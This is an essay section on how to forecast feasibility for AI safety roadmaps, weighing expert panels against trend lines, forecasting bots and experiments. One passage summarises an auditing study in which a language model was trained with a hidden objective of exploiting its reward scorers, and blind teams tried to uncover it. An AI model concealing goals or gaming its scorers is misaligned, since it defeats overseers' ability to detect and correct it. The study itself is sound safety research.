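### Experts against trend lines in energy

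Energy researchers have made the most direct comparison between experts and trends. In 2021, Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon published *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, which covers six technologies that had both expert forecasts and later cost data: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen. They also made forecasts from several past years with four statistical models, then compared both sets of forecasts with 2019 costs.

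The models follow one of two rules. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose a part costs $100 and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling. After three doublings it costs 100 × 0.8³, or about $51. If total production doubles every two years, this takes six years, and Moore's law gives the same result with a yearly fall of 10.6%. The rules diverge when the pace of production changes. If a government pays for a doubling every year, the part reaches $51 after three years under Wright's law, but still takes six under Moore's law.

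*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas of this kind on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to data up to some past year and checking its forecast against later data. Wright's law forecast best. Moore's law came close, because production had usually grown at a fairly steady rate.

In Meng's study, the models' 5–95% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. A range can contain the true cost just by being wide, and the experts' ranges tended to be narrower in the team's separate forecasts for 2030. The medians are therefore better evidence that the trends held useful information.

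The experts and the models also both tended to overestimate costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an EU account of the study, reports that the median forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. The researchers suggest that new climate policies and market forces had sped up progress. Experts can in principle anticipate a change in whatever drives a trend, which a trend line cannot, but these experts mostly did not.

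Experts do revise their forecasts when the data change. *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, by Beiter, Wiser and colleagues, found that wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be 50% lower than specialists had predicted in 2015. Costs had fallen much faster in those five years than the earlier panel had thought likely.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports a warning from Meng and colleagues that a few related technologies over at most ten years cannot show that models usually forecast better than experts. All six technologies in the study already worked, because a technology needs a price before it can have a price trend. The study compared predictions of how cheap a working technology would become, whereas people writing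 a safety roadmap often need to know whether a method will work at all. CMCC notes that experts are often the only source for emerging technologies without data.

### How the time horizon trend has fared

METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, is the closest equivalent to Moore's law for these agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years, and about every four months in the most recent data.

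At an 80% success rate, the best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about 15 minutes. Fourteen months later, a seven-month doubling time would give one hour, and a four-month doubling time would give about 2 hours and 50 minutes. In May 2026, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is close to the faster projection and about three times the slower one. The comparison is rough because METR had enlarged its set of tasks and its estimates have wide margins of error, but the result is hard to reconcile with a seven-month doubling time.

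The Forecasting Research Institute expert panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 implied a doubling about every seven months, almost exactly matching the slower trend. At the four-month pace, the forecast would have been about 6.5 hours instead of 3.4. Some panellists may have reasoned from the published trend and others may not have. Either way, the dispute between experts and trends matters less here than the choice of which period of data to extend, which itself requires judgement. Six years of data are more stable, but the latest 15 months are more relevant if something has changed.

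### Goals that have no trend

Forecasting from a trend requires repeated measurements of the same quantity over time and a target in the same units. The cost of mapping a neuron meets both conditions, so an author can extrapolate it to estimate when mapping a mouse brain will become affordable. "Understanding what an AI system is planning" has no unit, and researchers have no 2020 value to compare with a 2026 one.

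Researchers could start measuring a trend in safety methods. For example, outside testers could plant flaws in each new generation of models and record what share a detection method finds. One difficulty is that safety goals are often close to absolute. If a method misses 10% of flaws and the miss rate halves every year, it takes almost seven years to reach 0.1%, and it never reaches zero. A roadmap that assumes "reliable detection" therefore needs a maximum acceptable miss rate before anyone can use the trend to estimate a date.

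The other difficulty is that tests become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading AI tests often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. They recommend privately held tests and regular new questions. In a planted-flaw series, using new flaws each year would make scores harder to compare, since a rising score might only mean that the testers had chosen easier flaws. Keeping a secret set of old flaws alongside the new ones would help to show whether methods had improved or the tests had become easier.

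### Professionals against bots

Where no trend exists, an author might ask forecasters with a good record instead of specialists in the subject. Since 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus has run seasons in which ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions about future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots against the team of professionals, with zero meaning a tie and a minus sign meaning that the bots did worse:

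| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Each team's score uses the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is like giving the outcome 41% when the professionals gave it 50%. A gap of 0.26 is like giving it 49.9% when they gave it 50%. If the two teams were equally good, there would be a 93.5% chance of a gap at least as large as this summer's.

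Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best, so choosing forecasters by their record helped much more than adding forecasters.

Skilled forecasters have changed their minds about AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, and now thinks they are close. When the article appeared in August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. de Neufville discloses working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

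These contests use questions that resolve within months. In 2007 Nick Szabo, the computer scientist whose rule for unbuilt technology Sandberg and Bostrom adopted, suggested betting markets on the outcomes of experiments. He expected them to work where useful information exists but is scattered among many people. He thought they would attract few participants if the experiment was years away, and that the price would reflect only general ignorance if nobody had good information. The same limits apply to a bot, which can gather scattered evidence about a method faster than any panel, but that evidence may not exist.

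### A dispute over one word

Interested parties now dispute how AI forecasters should be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In February 2026 the institute published its panel's predictions of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, and a blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

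Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the word. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it would lose business if customers believed that software forecasts as well. It pointed out that the blog post left out a passage from the institute's full report in which many forecasters doubted what the milestone would mean. They noted that many questions concern data such as weather and share prices, which suit AI, and that with enough AI entries, one might beat the mark by luck.

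Both descriptions fit the same answers, because a superforecaster who thinks the test is easy to beat for the wrong reasons should give an early date. The blog post mentioned that people debated the significance of the achievement, but it left out the reasons for doubt. A reader who saw only "bullish" could still mistake a complaint about the test for a concession about AI.

By July the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute warned that its comparison with 2024 forecasts gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

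Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the 2024 forecasters, unlike Good Judgment's own teams, had worked mostly alone and rarely updated. It also cited an earlier finding by the institute that one language model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. This second objection matters most for a roadmap, because most feasibility assumptions have no market price for a bot to copy. *Not So Fast* also cited Metaculus, where professionals had led "by a large margin", but the summer results have removed that lead.

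### AI in place of an expert panel

Some researchers have used AI in place of specialists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a human panel and a simulated panel that estimate the same kinds of parameter. In *Scalable Delphi*, an AI panel came within 5.0 points of a human panel, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The first result is encouraging for AI panels, but the second raises doubts about the reliability of panels in general. If all three panels were estimating the same things, the AI panel was at least 11.6 points from the other human panel, and the comparison cannot show which human panel was right.

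In the ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the simulated experts' probabilities stayed within 15% of the human experts', but they varied less from one simulated expert to the next, which could mean agreement or only a lack of variety. The simulated experts' estimates were also less coherent. The human experts' estimates implied that total risk rises steadily as AI solves harder tasks, while the simulated ones implied that at some points a more capable AI system is less dangerous. An author can check any panel's numbers for contradictions like this before using them, even without knowing the right answers.

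A fairer comparison would have experts and AI systems forecast the same events before they happen. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from three AI companies with the median forecasts from an expert survey for six events. It also includes expert forecasts adjusted for the experts' past pessimism. One company made its forecasts on 16 June, while experts could answer until 27 July, so the experts may have had up to six weeks more news. Any scores calculated once the events resolve will have to allow for that.

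Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were worried about simulated experts but keen to test them, and recommended putting AI through the same structured process as people. For now, a feasibility roadmap could sensibly use AI to list objections and past failures that a small panel might miss, but leave out its probability estimates until someone has scored them on similar questions.

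### Falsifiable design

Szabo's rule could replace some of these opinions with experimental results. His essay *Falsifiable design* (2007), published on the blog Unenumerated, starts from patent law. A patent must describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it, which no proposal for an unbuilt technology can do. Szabo instead requires the designer to describe a programme of experiments that would lead to a working device if they succeed, and would show that the design probably can't work if they fail. The designer must also describe the uncertainties well enough for others to put probabilities on them and pick the cheapest informative test.

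The rule is stricter in some fields than in others. Szabo accepts mathematical proof in place of experiments in computer science, and known laws in simple physics such as spacecraft orbits. He also considers scaling up a proven rocket fairly predictable, but new materials and chemistry need tests. By this standard, the brain emulation roadmap needs few experiments on the price of computing and many on the level of biological detail required. AI safety is harder to place. An AI system is software, but developers train it instead of writing its rules by hand, so predicting its behaviour is closer to chemistry than to proving a theorem.

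In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment of the kind Szabo wanted. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues had one team train a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score its answers during training. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

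Before this experiment, whether auditors could uncover a deliberately hidden objective was largely a matter of opinion. The experiment showed that they could in at least one case and suggested that they probably need access, whereas a poll would have produced only a percentage. The evidence about access is only suggestive, because if access made no difference and one team was going to fail, it would have been the team without access a quarter of the time. The experiment also tested only one planted objective in one model, so it doesn't show that auditors could find a goal that arose by accident, which might leave fewer traces in the training data. A roadmap can now treat such audits as possible in favourable conditions, but it should stop assuming that outside auditors who can only talk to a model would do as well.

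Experts are still useful for deciding what to test first. In an invented plan, a method works only if two assumptions hold. A test of assumption A costs $4 million, and experts give A a 90% chance of holding. A test of B costs $1 million, and they give B a 30% chance. The author runs the other test only if the opening one succeeds:

- **A, then B:** 4 + 0.9 × 1 = $4.9 million on average.
- **B, then A:** 1 + 0.3 × 4 = $2.2 million on average.

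Starting with B remains cheaper unless B's chance of holding is above 97.5%. The experts could be badly wrong about B without changing this advice, so a simple poll is good enough for deciding where to start, though it would be a poor basis for forecasting a date.

### Asking experts for what they can judge

Experiments take time, so people still have to estimate some dates. Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, propose going back and forth between technical specialists and people who know about policy, economics and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on these outside factors gave wider ranges than those who were not. This should help because experts' ranges are usually too narrow, though wider ranges alone don't prove that forecasts are better. The approach suits carbon capture, where forecasters in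 the 2022 tournament expected far more than anyone paid to build. It would also suit safety methods that depend on a company or government choosing to adopt them.

Another approach is to ask experts about a technology's characteristics rather than its future dates or costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising. They then projected costs from how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

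A safety version could ask specialists how many separate parts of a method must work together, whether it needs the cooperation of the company that built the model, and whether anyone has repeated the method on a larger system. Sievert and colleagues could use decades of records for technologies that people had built and sold. To turn the specialists' answers into probabilities, somebody would first have to compile a comparable record of safety methods, including abandoned ones.

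### Scenarios with triggers

If no method gives a firm date for AGI, planners can prepare for several. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2026, advise using forecasts to build scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would be grave. Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach to the early arrival of AGI.

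They also recommend triggers, observable events that force a planner to reconsider. The two they suggest are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI doing more than half of AI research. Different policies need different evidence. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, and help for workers should respond to what happens in the job market. Investment in innovation can continue whatever the forecasts say.

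A trigger is only useful if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and must be ready when AI can complete a 160-hour project, about a month of human work. Work on the safeguard has to start when the time horizon reaches 27 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, or seven hours if it doubles every four months. A trigger set at "several weeks" would be too late at either pace, because even two weeks of work, or 80 hours, is only one doubling short of the target and leaves four to seven months.

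The research trigger has a different weakness, which is that outsiders cannot see how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI. According to the RAND paper, the companies are best placed to measure this but may be reluctant to do so alone, for fear of competitors and regulators. The paper suggests common standards or agreements to share information. Until those exist, planners need a public substitute, and METR's time horizon is a reasonable one.

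They add that a bare forecast helps little in choosing between actions. A funder who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular grant would change that chance. Conditional forecasts are more useful, such as how likely a method is to work by 2030 with $10 million a year and how likely without it.

### When AI does the research

Nearly all the time estimates in older roadmaps assumed that humans would do the research. For example, most of the Wellcome Trust's estimate for mapping a mouse brain was the cost of people correcting the software's mistakes. Respondents to the survey of AI safety priorities were asked what $10 million would achieve in two years, and they must have had mostly human labour in mind. De Neufville notes that AI systems can now solve important open problems in mathematics. That affects some assumptions far more than others.

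Assumptions about proofs become outdated fastest. Szabo exempted mathematics from his demand for experiments, and AI can make progress on checkable proofs without waiting for laboratory experiments. Specialists in the survey disagreed sharply about AI with provable safety guarantees. Those who rated it intractable because the proofs would take too many expert years should reconsider, though there is less reason to do so for those who doubted that anyone could state the right property to prove.

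When a project mixes thinking with physical experiments, the part that AI doesn't speed up limits how much time it can save. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the project tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/10 of its original time. A ten-year estimate falls to 1.9 years if 90% of the work speeds up, but only to 5.5 years if half of it does. In brain emulation, AI may speed up the correction of traced neurons, but it can't shorten a ten-minute recording of a living fish.

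Checking can also be a slow part of making a roadmap, because AI can produce the text much faster than people can check its assumptions. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, with people directing, fact-checking and revising, but the published summary still contained a misreading of Grace and colleagues' question on full automation.

An author can prepare for this by noting beside each duration when it was estimated, how much of it is human thinking, and how much is physical work or waiting. Faster research does not necessarily help safety, because it also brings forward the systems that a method has to control. Suppose a monitoring method and the AI system that will need it are both four years away, and trials with people take up two of the method's four years. If AI makes the rest of the work on the method ten times faster, the method will be ready in 2.2 years.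 If 90% of the work on the AI system speeds up as much, that system will arrive in about nine months, almost a year and a half before the method.
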